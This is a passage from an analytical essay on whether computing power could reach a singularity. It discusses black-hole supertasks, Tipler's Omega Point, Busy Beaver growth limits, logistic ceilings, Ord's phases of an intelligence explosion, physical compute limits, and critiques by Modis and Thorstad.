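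A spacetime that allows this is called a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth. It contains a path on which infinite time passes, and a single event that signals can reach from every point on that path. The computer follows the path, and the observer travels to the event.

For example, the computer could test Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It checks 4, 6, 8 and so on forever, and sends a signal only if it finds an exception. If the observer reaches the event without receiving a signal, she knows the conjecture is true.

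In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi worked out a version with a rotating black hole. This kind of black hole has an outer horizon and an inner horizon, and nothing that crosses the outer one can get back out. The computer orbits outside while the observer falls in. She reaches the inner horizon after a finite time by her own clock, and by then signals from the computer's entire infinite future can reach her. For a black hole with ten million times the mass of the Sun, the fall between the two horizons takes about a minute.

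A black hole that doesn't rotate has no inner horizon unless it is electrically charged. Without an inner horizon, signals that the computer sent too late would not reach the observer before she was destroyed at the centre. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) points out that even with a rotating hole, she has to cross the outer horizon to have the computer's whole history in her past, so she can never report the result to anyone who stayed behind.

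The computer could be an ordinary laptop that does the same number of operations every second forever, so its computing power has no singularity. The rate at which its signals reach the observer, measured by her clock, goes to infinity as she approaches the inner horizon. Close to the horizon, the time she has left before reaching it halves after each fixed interval of the computer's time, so she sees the computer follow the schedule of a Zeno machine.

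### Obstacles at the inner horizon

Light from the computer gains energy as its arrival speeds up, an effect called blueshift. If the computer sent a steady beam forever, the observer would receive infinite energy. Etesi and Németi avoid this by having the computer send one short coded message, and only if it finds something. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in some Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, the blueshift would also amplify even slight thermal noise from other sources until communication was all but impossible.

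Small disturbances from outside also grow without limit at the black hole's inner horizon and turn it into a real singularity in the curvature of spacetime. The observer might survive, because the forces that stretch her could still be finite. Etesi and Németi cite the physicist Amos Ori's calculation that crossing the horizon would distort an object by at most one part in 10^55, for a black hole of ten million solar masses and a disturbance a million years old. They acknowledge that very energetic light might create new particles there, and that their analysis leaves out quantum effects.

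Quantum limits on clocks are a more serious problem. The observer has to distinguish a message that arrives just before the inner horizon from no message at all. Etesi and Németi use a formula under which a clock that runs for a time ΔT has an error of at least

Δt = (ΔT × t_P²)^(1/3)

where t_P is the Planck time. They argue that she can keep making her clock more precise as ΔT shrinks. But when ΔT is one Planck time, the formula gives an error of one Planck time, which is as long as the time she has left. They accept that the plan might fail if no shorter time has any meaning.

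For a hole of ten million solar masses that spins at half the maximum rate, the time she has left halves roughly every 11 seconds of the computer's time. If she starts with one second left, her remaining time reaches the Planck time after 144 halvings, which gives her only about 25 minutes of computing. She could have had the same 25 minutes by waiting outside. A hole a thousand times as massive, with the same relative spin, would give her about 18 days.

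The computer also has to last forever, but black holes slowly evaporate. A hole of ten million solar masses would evaporate in roughly 10^88 years, after which signals would have no inner horizon to reach. Before then, the computer would need energy to operate and to make small corrections to its orbit, and ever more memory to store its results. If dark energy is constant, the computer could collect only a finite amount of energy and memory.

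Hogarth (1994), in *Non-Turing Computers and Non-Turing Computability*, assumes these resources are available because he wants to know what the laws of physics allow when materials are not in short supply. Etesi and Németi similarly distinguish what a physical theory permits from what our universe contains. This is a reasonable way to study the theory, but it can't show that a finite universe could run such a computer.

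It is also unclear whether the laws of physics themselves allow it. Roger Penrose conjectured that realistic conditions never produce a spacetime in which the past fails, in certain ways, to determine the future. Every Malament–Hogarth spacetime violates this conjecture, known as strong cosmic censorship. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) presents a model of computers based on classical physics, in which a computer can do more than a Turing machine only if it operates in a Malament–Hogarth spacetime.

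Other spacetimes of this kind avoid some of these problems but introduce new ones. In one, the computer would need infinite fuel to follow its path. In another, time loops back on itself, so the observer could return to her own past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether any such supertask is possible in our universe.

### Tipler's Omega Point

A collapsing universe could make computers faster without limit. But Lloyd's calculation showed that radiation alone would not supply enough energy for infinitely many operations before the collapse ended. Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory relies on a stronger source, the energy of an uneven collapse in which space shrinks at different rates in different directions.

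In the simplest uneven collapse, the volume of a region is proportional to the time left, τ, and the energy density of the uneven motion is proportional to 1/τ². The energy in the region therefore grows as 1/τ. If a civilisation could use a fixed share of it, the maximum number of operations per second would also grow as 1/τ. The maximum total would then grow as log(1/τ), which goes to infinity as τ falls to zero. The steps speed up on the same schedule as the Zeno machine's, but here the collapse supplies the growing energy.

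The parts of the civilisation also have to stay in contact. Near the end of an ordinary collapse, light has too little time to cross the universe, so distant regions can no longer exchange signals. But while space shrinks in only one direction, light can cross it in that direction. Tipler supposed that the civilisation would steer the collapse so that space shrank in different directions in turn, allowing signals to cross the universe infinitely many times.

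Like the members of Hutter's virtual society, the inhabitants would have an infinite subjective future. Sandberg explains that the universe ends in finite proper time (the time shown by a clock travelling with them) but not in finite subjective time, and there is no time after the end.

Computing power would have a singularity in this model, but nobody could read the result of an infinite calculation. An inhabitant testing Goldbach's conjecture would have checked only finitely many numbers at every moment of her life. She might find an exception, but if there were none, she would never know.

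An infinite total also requires growth to continue through the last instant. If computing power grows as 1/τ from one second before the end until one Planck time before it, the civilisation does only about 100 times as many operations as it would in one second at its starting speed. If quantum gravity stops the growth at that point, the total is finite.

A more basic problem is that the theory requires the universe to collapse. With constant dark energy, the universe's expansion keeps accelerating and never reverses. The event horizon would also prevent any civilisation from reaching most of the galaxies it needed to steer. The evidence that dark energy may be changing does not solve this problem. If dark energy faded away, a flat universe would keep expanding ever more slowly. It would collapse only if dark energy became negative and pulled space together, and measurements of past expansion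 can't show that this will happen.

### The halting problem

Another objection to supertasks comes from the theory of computation. The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever, and no Turing machine can solve it. Suppose that some program could. We could then write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and does the opposite of what the first predicts, so the first program's prediction would be wrong.

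A Zeno machine with unlimited memory and a lasting output could solve the halting problem. It would run the given program and turn on a lamp if the program stopped. If the lamp was still dark after one second, that would mean the program runs forever. Hogarth shows that the observer in a Malament–Hogarth spacetime could solve the problem in the same way.

According to the version of the physical Church–Turing thesis that Ord uses, a finite physical machine can never compute anything that a Turing machine can't, even with unlimited energy, memory and time. If this is true, no machine can carry out infinitely many steps of any program we choose and give us a readable result in a finite time.

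The argument is valid, but it depends on the thesis, which Ord describes as unproven, though it is the default assumption in computer science and physics. Supporters of the thesis sometimes point out that several mathematicians defined computation in different ways and that all their definitions proved equivalent. Hogarth replies that all these definitions assume that nobody can complete infinitely many steps. Their equivalence therefore can't show that this assumption is true.

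### Ord's limits on growth

The thesis also limits how fast physical quantities can grow. Ord derives these limits from the Busy Beaver function, BB(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n internal states can take before it stops, starting with a blank memory. Machines that run forever are excluded.

This function eventually outgrows every function that a Turing machine can compute. If we had a list of its values, we could solve the halting problem by running a program for the corresponding number of steps. If the program hadn't stopped by then, it never would. A measurable quantity that grew faster than BB(n) would also work, because we could run the program for the measured number of steps. The thesis therefore rules out any such quantity.

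Ord applies the same reasoning to quantities that go to infinity on a definite date. Such a quantity must eventually stay below BB(1/τ), where τ is the time left until that date. The table compares this limit with two of the singular curves described earlier.

| Time left, τ | 1/τ | e^(1/τ) | Ord's upper limit, BB(1/τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 7.4 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 20 | 21 |
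| 1/4 | 4 | 55 | 107 |
| 1/5 | 5 | 148 | 47,176,870 |
| 1/6 | 6 | 403 | more than a tower of fifteen 10s |

In the last entry, each 10 is the exponent of the one below it. The second curve starts above the limit, which is allowed because the limit only has to hold from some point onwards. There is also a lower limit, which rules out curves that go to infinity extraordinarily slowly. Both curves stay above it.

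The thesis therefore restricts the shape of a singular curve without ruling out singularities. Measuring a hyperbola close to its date of infinity would not help solve the halting problem, because an ordinary computer can already calculate 1/τ. Even if the thesis is false, similar limits would probably apply. A machine that could solve the halting problem for Turing machines still could not solve it for machines of its own kind, whose Busy Beaver function would grow even faster.

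The thesis rules out a programmable machine that combines singular speed, unlimited memory and an output that survives the singularity, but it doesn't rule out singular speed alone. A three-bit machine could cycle through its eight states faster and faster, and pass every finite speed within a second, without computing anything that an ordinary computer can't. Only the limits on time, energy and the size of its parts would stop it.

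## Very fast growth that stops at a finite level

A bounded transition is a period of very fast growth that levels off at a finite level. If physics rules out infinite computing power, any feedback loop that seems to be heading for a singularity must eventually level off or decline. How much it changes before then depends on how high the limit is and whether growth gets anywhere near it.

### How a ceiling changes the equations

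The simplest growth law with a ceiling is the logistic equation,

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

where A is computing power and K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and growth is exponential. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen to half of k. A then approaches K ever more slowly, which gives the curve an S shape.

The S-curve stays close to the exponential until it reaches a sizable fraction of its ceiling. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated the gap. The exponential is 15% higher when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, and twice as high when the S-curve has reached 50%. At 1% of the ceiling, they differ by only about 1%. If the ceiling is 10^30 times the starting level, the two curves therefore agree to within about 1% over the first 28 powers of ten of growth.

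The same bracket puts a ceiling on hyperbolic growth:

dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/K)

Without the bracket, this is the hyperbola from the earlier worked example, which starts at 1 and becomes infinite at year ten. The table compares the hyperbola with a curve whose ceiling is one million.

| Time | Hyperbola | With a ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 3.7 days before year ten | 1,000 | 993 |
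| 8.8 hours before year ten | 10,000 | 9,160 |
| Year ten | infinite | 87,200 |
| 1 hour after | no value | 451,000 |
| 2 hours after | no value | 999,950 |

Solving the equation shows that the bounded curve reaches any level A later than the hyperbola does, by almost exactly

(10/K) × log(A/(1 − A/K)) years

The delay in reaching half the ceiling is about 73 minutes in a climb of ten years. With a ceiling of 10^30, the curves agree to within 1% until A passes 10^26. A hyperbola could therefore fit real growth across 26 powers of ten even if that growth never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that a hyperbola probably stops fitting at an earlier date than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level.

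A realistic model has to limit how fast computing power grows, as well as how high. With the ceiling K set at 10^30, the bounded curve still climbs from 10^26 to nearly its full height in about three billionths of a billionth of a second.

Ord writes the general case as f(A) − g(A), where f is the original growth law and g is a drag that starts out negligible and equals f at the ceiling. The drag could come from running out of possible improvements. It could also come from the strain of managing something ever larger and more complex, which might stop growth well before anyone found the best design. Jones's equation can't represent either case because each doubling makes further progress harder by the same proportion but never impossible. Ord considers this a by-product of the equation's simple form.

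Growth can also peak and fall back. Sandberg describes a model by the political scientist Rein Taagepera in which population and technology drive each other's growth, and both grow hyperbolically while resources are plentiful. If resources run short before people learn to recycle, the population levels off and then probably declines. If people learn to recycle in time, hyperbolic growth continues until it meets another limit.

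Several bounded transitions can follow one another. Sandberg also reviews a model of cities in which wealth and innovation rise as population to a power β above one. With unlimited resources, such a city would reach a singularity, but the model's developers expected it to run short of resources and collapse unless an innovation raised the limit. The time between these innovations must shrink in inverse proportion to population to the power β − 1. With β = 1.2, a city 32 times as large has half as long to find the next one. A chain of bounded transitions could in principle add up to a singularity, but only if sufficiently powerful innovations kept arriving at ever shorter intervals.

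### Ord's phases

Computing power can grow only as fast as the minimum generation time discussed earlier allows, and only up to a ceiling. Ord uses these two limits to divide an intelligence explosion into phases. While humans do all the research, growth is exponential at human speed. As AI takes over, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Growth finally slows as computing power nears the ceiling.

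Suppose each round of improvement doubles computing power and takes 12 months when humans do the work. Once AI takes over, each round is 10% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Suppose also that computing power cannot exceed 10^20 times its level when AI took over.

| Phase | Time taken | Rise in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds getting shorter | 9.2 years | 17 million-fold |
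| One-month rounds, up to a tenth of the ceiling | 3.3 years | 600 billion-fold |
| From 10% to 90% of the ceiling | 6 months | 9-fold |

If doubling times had no minimum, computing power on this schedule would become infinite after ten years. With the minimum, it reaches nine tenths of its ceiling after about 13 years. Most of the increase comes after doubling times have stopped falling, when growth is exponential at machine speed. This phase lasts about a third as long as the acceleration before it but produces a much larger rise.

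It also matters which limit growth reaches first. If the ceiling were only a million times the starting level, growth would reach it after about 20 doublings, before the rounds had shrunk to a month, so there would be no period of exponential growth at machine speed.

Something similar may have happened before. According to Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson found that three exponential modes of growth fit estimates of world output over the last two million years. He identified them with hunting, farming and industry, which had doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Each new mode grew roughly a hundred times as fast as the last, and each transition took less than one doubling time of the old mode. If another change of this size followed, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hutter reports that Hanson expects a doubling time of a month, or possibly a week. Two past changes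 are little evidence for a forecast, but they show that growth can speed up greatly and then settle into a new exponential.

### Where the ceiling might be

Ord thinks self-improving AI could level off far below the limits of intelligence itself, although discussions sometimes assume that only those limits would stop it. He suggests several possible causes. The best neural network may be much worse than the best program that could run on the same machine. Training data may lack whole kinds of knowledge, especially knowledge that people can't put into words. An AI might also stall because of some weakness in its original design. Two intelligence explosions that began from different systems could therefore end at different levels.

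Most of these ceilings apply to intelligence, but two apply directly to computing power. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars. Using all the others would allow about 38 more doublings. If computing power grew fivefold a year, it would need all those stars within about 16 years, but light takes tens of thousands of years to reach most of them.

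### How much room is left

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies use, does about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second and draws 700 watts. The world's AI chips in 2026 have the combined computing power of very roughly 30 million H100s, or about 3 × 10^22 operations per second.

The nearest practical limit is the power supply. The world generates electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 trillion watts. If all of it powered chips as efficient as the H100, they would do about 5 × 10^24 operations per second, which would require five billion chips. Better chips would raise that total, but Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that conventional silicon chips could become only about 200 times as efficient as the chips of that time.

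The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. That much power could erase at most about 10^47 bits per second at room temperature, according to Landauer's limit. An arithmetic operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits, so the table assumes a thousand per operation.

| Energy and chips | Operations per second | Doublings from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The world's AI chips in 2026 | 3 × 10^22 | 0 |
| All the world's electricity, with chips like the H100 | 5 × 10^24 | 7 |
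| The same electricity, with the best silicon chips | 10^27 | 15 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth, with the best silicon chips | 5 × 10^31 | 31 |
| The Sun's whole output, at Landauer's limit | 10^44 | 72 |

If computing power doubles every 18 months, 15 doublings take 22 years and 72 take 108 years. If it grows fivefold a year, 15 doublings take about 6 years and 72 take about 31 years.

The last row is not an absolute limit, because reversible computers can avoid most erasures. Colder computers could also erase more bits with the same energy, but they would need far more surface to radiate the heat. Radiating the Sun's whole output at room temperature would take a sphere about 1.7 times as wide as the Earth's orbit. At a tenth of that temperature, the computers could erase ten times as many bits but would need 10,000 times the surface.

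Practical constraints also limit how fast computing power can grow. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power supply and chip production among the tightest constraints. That is about 400 times the roughly 5 × 10^26 operations used in the largest known runs of 2025. Building more power stations and factories would raise this limit over time.

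Krauss and Starkman's cosmic limit of 1.35 × 10^120 applies to total computation, so it should be compared with another total, such as the operations in one training run. Starting from 5 × 10^26 operations, training runs would reach the limit in about 134 years if they grew fivefold a year, or in about 466 years if they doubled every 18 months.

These dates are only rough, because training runs are counted in arithmetic operations and the cosmic limit is counted in bits. If each operation used a thousand bits, the dates would come 4 and 15 years sooner. The speed of light would also end the trend earlier. If computing power grew fivefold a year from its 2026 level, a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would run out of matter after about 90 years, even if it turned everything it reached into Lloyd's ultimate laptops.

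A thousandfold error in any of these limits makes little difference to the date, because it amounts to only ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024). Ten doublings take 15 years at a doubling every 18 months, about 4 years at fivefold growth a year, and ten months in the example of Ord's phases. But the difference is small only while growth is exponential or faster. Under cubic growth, with computing expanding through space at the speed of light, a thousandfold rise takes nine times as long as all the growth before it.

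*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that effective compute could rise by 20 to 30 powers of ten, or 66 to 100 doublings, before it reaches physical limits. Effective compute includes gains from more efficient software, so the estimate isn't directly comparable with the table.

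An estimate of how much room there is for growth is different from an estimate of how far AI would get in a short time. For software alone, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, gave about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

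### Modis's argument from S-curves

Modis argues that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. He also tries to estimate how close the curve's ceiling is, starting from the "knee", which Kurzweil describes as the point where growth seems to turn sharply upwards. Modis notes that an exponential has no such point, because changing the vertical scale moves the apparent bend. He therefore redefines the knee as the time when growth begins to have a serious effect on society.

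In Modis's examples, the knee comes at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. He places the knee of American oil production in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses for personal transport. By then, total production had reached about 7% of its eventual ceiling, so the ceiling was about 14 times as high. Modis infers that if computing is at its knee now, as Kurzweil believed, its ceiling is only about ten times its current level.

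But the mathematics doesn't connect a technology's effect on society with its distance from a ceiling. Modis applied the argument to the number of transistors on a chip and expected at most three more doublings, an eightfold rise. He cited Intel's forthcoming Poulson processor, which had 3.1 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, released ten years later, has 80 billion, about 26 times as many. The H100 is a different kind of chip from the Intel processors in his data, but it shows that his ceiling did not apply to chips in general.

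Modis's own population figures show how hard it is to predict a curve's ceiling from its early part. An S-curve fitted to the years since 1900 stays below 10 billion people throughout this century. One fitted to the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion, give or take 75%. Modis suggests that the smaller curve might be one step in the larger one, since a series of S-curves can itself form an S-curve. He uses the same point to answer Kurzweil, who argued that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limit. Modis is right that a series of technologies in a finite world must also level off, but his argument doesn't establish when that would happen.

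Modis (2024) also tests the singularity against history in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, using 28 major milestones from the big bang to the Internet. He assumes that all the milestones were equally important and defines importance as the complexity a milestone added multiplied by the time until the next one. The sooner the next milestone came, the more complexity a milestone must therefore have added. He fits both an exponential and an S-curve to the resulting complexity values, plotted against milestone number instead of date.

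On the exponential curve, the next five milestones would have come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Each gap was a little less than half the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have occurred by about 2021. Modis saw none of the five and took this as evidence for the S-curve, on which the next two would come in 2033 and 2078. The missing milestones are evidence against a singularity on the exponential schedule, but not against one on a slower schedule.

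Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than his S-curve predicted. He fitted a new curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, and expects the next one around 2050. The peak of complexity, which fell on the 1990 milestone in the earlier study, now falls just before the 2023 one. Because the new estimate puts the peak decades later, it is weak evidence that complexity has already peaked. Complexity in this sense is also a very different quantity from operations per second.

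Culpepper (2015) objects in *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, a guest post on the Singularity Weblog, that Modis never identifies what would stop technology. In the logistic equation for animals, K stands for a supply of food or space, and Modis names no equivalent for technology. This criticism is fair, but Culpepper's own view, that technology has no ceiling because imagination has none, does not apply to computing power, which needs matter and energy.

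Finite resources rule out infinite computing power, as Modis says. But that limit alone doesn't rule out 72 more doublings, which would multiply computing power by more than 10^21.

### The argument that the limits are too distant to matter

Hutter expects physics to prevent a strict singularity, but he thinks growth in computing could still transform the world because today's computers are so far from physical limits. He would count turning the whole Earth into "computronium", matter arranged into the best possible computer, as a reasonable approximation to a true singularity. Sandberg similarly says that the limits on stored information are very wide and at most rule out an infinite amount.

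This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that physical limits rule out dramatic change, but a distant ceiling doesn't mean that growth will reach it. There are 72 doublings between today's AI chips and the Sun's output. Suppose that computing power initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year, and that it follows the power law A^r from the section on feedback, with no limit below the ceiling.

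| Growth law | Time to rise by 72 doublings |
|---|---|
| r = 1.3 | less than 5 years |
| r = 1 | 72 years |
| r = 0.9 | about 2,100 years |

The ceiling is the same in all three cases. Whether growth approaches it within a lifetime depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next, and physical limits don't determine that.

Hutter accepts that engineering difficulties and other obstacles could stop the process well before the planet became computronium. The result might then be only another change of growth mode like Hanson's, or something less spectacular. He thinks the most likely reason a singularity wouldn't happen is that people decide against it, though he doesn't consider this very likely either.

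He also distinguishes two kinds of growth. A fixed amount of matter can be made to compute more efficiently until it has become computronium, and more computers of the same efficiency can be built until the accessible matter runs out. Computing power currently grows in both ways, and either could stall first.

### Thorstad's case for an early slowdown

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the feedback is strong enough. He argues that there is too little support for the growth assumptions behind the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He gives five reasons: such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up the rest, physical resources are limited, and past improvements in hardware have produced much smaller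 improvements in intelligence.

Thorstad's last point responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treats the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom suggests that AI's intelligence has doubled about every 18 months. If human effort stayed constant, recalcitrance must have fallen in inverse proportion to intelligence. Once AI supplies the effort, and supplies more as it gets smarter, growth follows the squared law and has a singularity. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

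Whether intelligence has grown slowly depends on how we measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose strength has risen in roughly a straight line on chess's Elo rating scale. But that scale is logarithmic, so if a program gains 50 points a year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise tenfold every eight years, which is exponential growth. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it doesn't support Bostrom's 18-month figure, which depends just as much on the choice of scale.

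A stronger reply to Thorstad is that research could speed up even if no AI became more intelligent. A thousand times as much computing power could run a thousand times as many AI researchers at the present level. Under Jones's equation with λ = 0.8, they would make progress about 250 times as fast if they could share the work. The equation already assumes that ideas get harder to find, and it still has a singularity when λ is greater than β. Thorstad's point about ideas is therefore not decisive by itself, though he offers it as only one of several reasons for doubt.

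His reasons are stronger in combination. Suppose that extra computing power raises the useful amount of research labour only as its logarithm, because most of the additional researchers get in one another's way or wait for experiments. Jones's equation then becomes

dA/dt = c(log A)^λ A^(1−β)

where c sets the overall speed. A logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any power, so if β is even slightly above zero, growth ends up slower than exponential. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether additional computing power keeps increasing research output as a power or only as a logarithm. Past data can't settle this, for the reasons given earlier.

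Even a feedback loop that faded early could have large effects. A thousandfold rise takes only ten doublings, so if each took a month, the acceleration would need to last only ten months. Computing power would then be about 3 × 10^25 operations per second, still only 3% of what the best silicon chips could do with the electricity the world already generates.
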